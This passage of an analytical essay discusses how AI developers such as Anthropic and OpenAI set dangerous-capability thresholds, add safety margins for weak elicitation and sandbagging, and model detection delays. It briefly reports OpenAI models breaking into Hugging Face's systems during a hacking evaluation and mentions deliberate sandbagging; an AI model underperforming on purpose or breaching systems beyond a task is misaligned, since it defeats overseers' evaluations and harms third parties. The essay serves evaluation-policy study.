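The margin of 6.6 points covers only random error. If testers typically get scores six points below what a model can achieve, the evaluator has to add those six points to the estimate before adding the margin, which raises the upper bound to 162.6.

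### What Anthropic and OpenAI do when they are unsure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective 8 July) describes its thresholds mostly in words. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The policy recommends that any developer with such a model make "a strong argument" that it won't make catastrophic misuse significantly more likely. The policy doesn't define how strong the argument must be, and Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible for automated research. These would serve much the same purpose as the ICES trigger.

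An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to keep its ordinary safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but it didn't put a number on that margin. The first version committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, the policy has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers pause, the least careful ones set the pace of development. Fishing quotas have the same weakness when some fleets ignore them.

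In July 2026, Anthropic found it hard to be fully confident whether Claude Opus 5 had crossed its threshold for known weapons, so it treated the model as over the threshold. On each automated test, it used the highest score from several versions of the model to estimate the upper limit of the model's ability. Those scores were 0.80 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers a score of 0.80 or higher notable. Being cautious was relatively easy because Anthropic already had the safeguards.

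Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was below the threshold for novel weapons, although it matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on several automated tests. The main evidence was that Opus 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on open-ended work, such as a protein-design test with only three runs. Anthropic held no trials with people for Opus 5. The comparison supports ranking Opus 5 below Mythos 5, but it doesn't measure how far either model is from the threshold.

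OpenAI has come closer to acting on an upper bound. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) proposes responding to sandbagging either by finding a way of testing that overcomes it or by using "a conservative upper bound" on what the model can do. The framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. At the Critical level, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

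In August 2026, early tests suggested that Astra, a model still in development, might be able to break into many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company "cannot rule out" a Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI paused work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. This graded response resembles the sloping part of a harvest control rule more than a full halt.

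Further tests removed the doubt when Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared it Critical on 1 September. If OpenAI had waited for that result, work on the model would have continued under weaker controls for another 25 days. However, one correct early warning can't show how often such warnings would be false.

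OpenAI was also changing the rule while applying it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework. New evidence can justify a new rule, as when ICES revises a reference point. But a company that rewrites its rule when a valuable model reaches the threshold has an interest in the result, so Cope's advice to agree on the rule beforehand matters.

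### How thin testing delays detection

Even a generous margin may not help if few tests can detect abilities near the threshold. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem mathematically. It places all dangerous abilities on one scale and assumes that evaluators judge an AI model by the most dangerous thing it does in a test. It also assumes that tests can miss an ability but never give a false alarm.

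If *r*(*y*) is the sensitivity of the tests at danger level *y*, the chance that evaluators have noticed a crossing of threshold *T* by the time models reach level *Y* is:

1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*y*) d*y*), with the integral running from *T* to *Y*

With a constant sensitivity *k*, this becomes 1 − exp(−*k*(*Y* − *T*)). One unit past the threshold, the chance is 86% if *k* is 2 and 39% if *k* is 0.5.

In their example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and danger rises by one unit per time step. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results for strong and weak testing:

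| Testing | Average delay in steps | Chance of never noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | 0.5 | Near zero |
| Weak throughout | 1.5 | Just under 10% |
| Strong up to level 6, then very thin | Just under 0.5 | About 10% |
| Weak up to level 6, then very thin | 1.27 | 40% |

The average detection delay includes only the crossings that evaluators notice, so it can fall when testing gets worse. When weak testing thinned out, the average delay fell from 1.5 to 1.27 steps because evaluators missed many of the late crossings. An agency that judged its tests by their average delay would think they had improved. When Bova and colleagues moved the threshold into the thinly tested range, the chance of missing a crossing rose above 80%, even for evaluators with strong tests at lower levels.

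Testing only above the threshold would also be a mistake, since evaluators would have little warning that models were approaching it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between tests near the current level of AI and more severe ones. Their model's figures are illustrative, and real evaluators don't know their tests' sensitivity at levels no model has reached. Still, it shows the danger of retiring tests that have become too easy before harder ones are ready.

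### Simulating an evaluation policy

The approach Winker and colleagues used on fishing rates could also test a developer's safety policy before anyone relies on it. Like the harder test of capability estimates, the simulation could start with invented AI models and flawed scores. It would estimate each model's ability and then apply the policy, such as adding safeguards when the upper bound of the estimate passes the threshold. Each decision would then affect later models and data. For instance, a pause would slow development, and stricter safeguards would hide some abilities from outside testers.

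The organisers would count how often a dangerous model was released without adequate safeguards and how often a harmless one was delayed needlessly. Poor elicitation is common enough to belong in the reference set, but deliberate sandbagging could go in the robustness set until someone knows how common it is.

Even a calculation for a single release shows why such a test would be useful. Suppose the threshold is 155 and the estimate has a standard error of 4. Under one policy, the developer acts if the estimate is above the threshold, and under the other, it acts if the estimate's 95% upper bound is above the threshold.

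| True situation | Error | Acting on the estimate | Acting on the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model at 150, tested well | Needless safeguards | 11% | 65% |
| Model at 157, tested well | Missed danger | 31% | 2% |
| Model at 157, tests fall six points short | Missed danger | 84% | 26% |

A margin meant to keep the risk below 5% leaves it at 26% when the tests fail to elicit a model's full capabilities. Similarly, the ICES target rates carried more risk than intended once the simulation included the full management cycle. To restore the 5% risk for a model exactly at the threshold, the developer would have to act on any estimate above 142.4. This would impose needless safeguards on the well-tested model at 150 about 97% of the time. Better elicitation would cost less than such a wide margin.

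### Decisions that cannot be taken back

A fishing quota lasts a year, so managers can partly correct a mistake when they set the next year's quota. An AI developer has a similar option if it keeps a model's weights private and sells access over the internet. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that misuse of such models is relatively low-stakes, because small-scale misuse will probably come first and the developer can then withdraw the model.

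This depends on the first serious misuse being small. OpenAI's framework concentrates on harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy, and withdrawing the model afterwards would be too late to prevent them. The weights could also be stolen before the developer noticed a problem. And some harm can happen before release. OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks after other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation.

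Developers can make their decisions more like yearly quotas by releasing a model in stages. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities before expanding it. Each stage provides evidence for the next, and developers could accept a smaller chance of error as the steps become harder to reverse. With the same threshold and standard error, a developer that accepted a 20% chance of error for a closed trial would allow any model with an estimate up to 151.6. Accepting 5% for public access without the stronger safeguards would lower the cut-off to 148.4, and accepting 0.1% for publishing the weights would lower it to 142.6.

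Publishing weights requires a further allowance, because people can keep improving the elicitation for years and train the model further. The developer has to consider the most that anyone will ever get out of the model, which today's tests don't measure. If the developer allowed for a gain as large as GPT-4 Turbo's 38 points on the memory-flaw benchmark, as well as the 0.1% margin, it could publish weights only for models with estimates below about 105. That would exclude Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that scores 130. If the developer instead allowed for nine points, the largest gain in the tests of Mythos 5, the cut-off would be about 134 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would fall below it. Whether the developer could safely publish such a model would therefore depend almost entirely on a guess about future elicitation.
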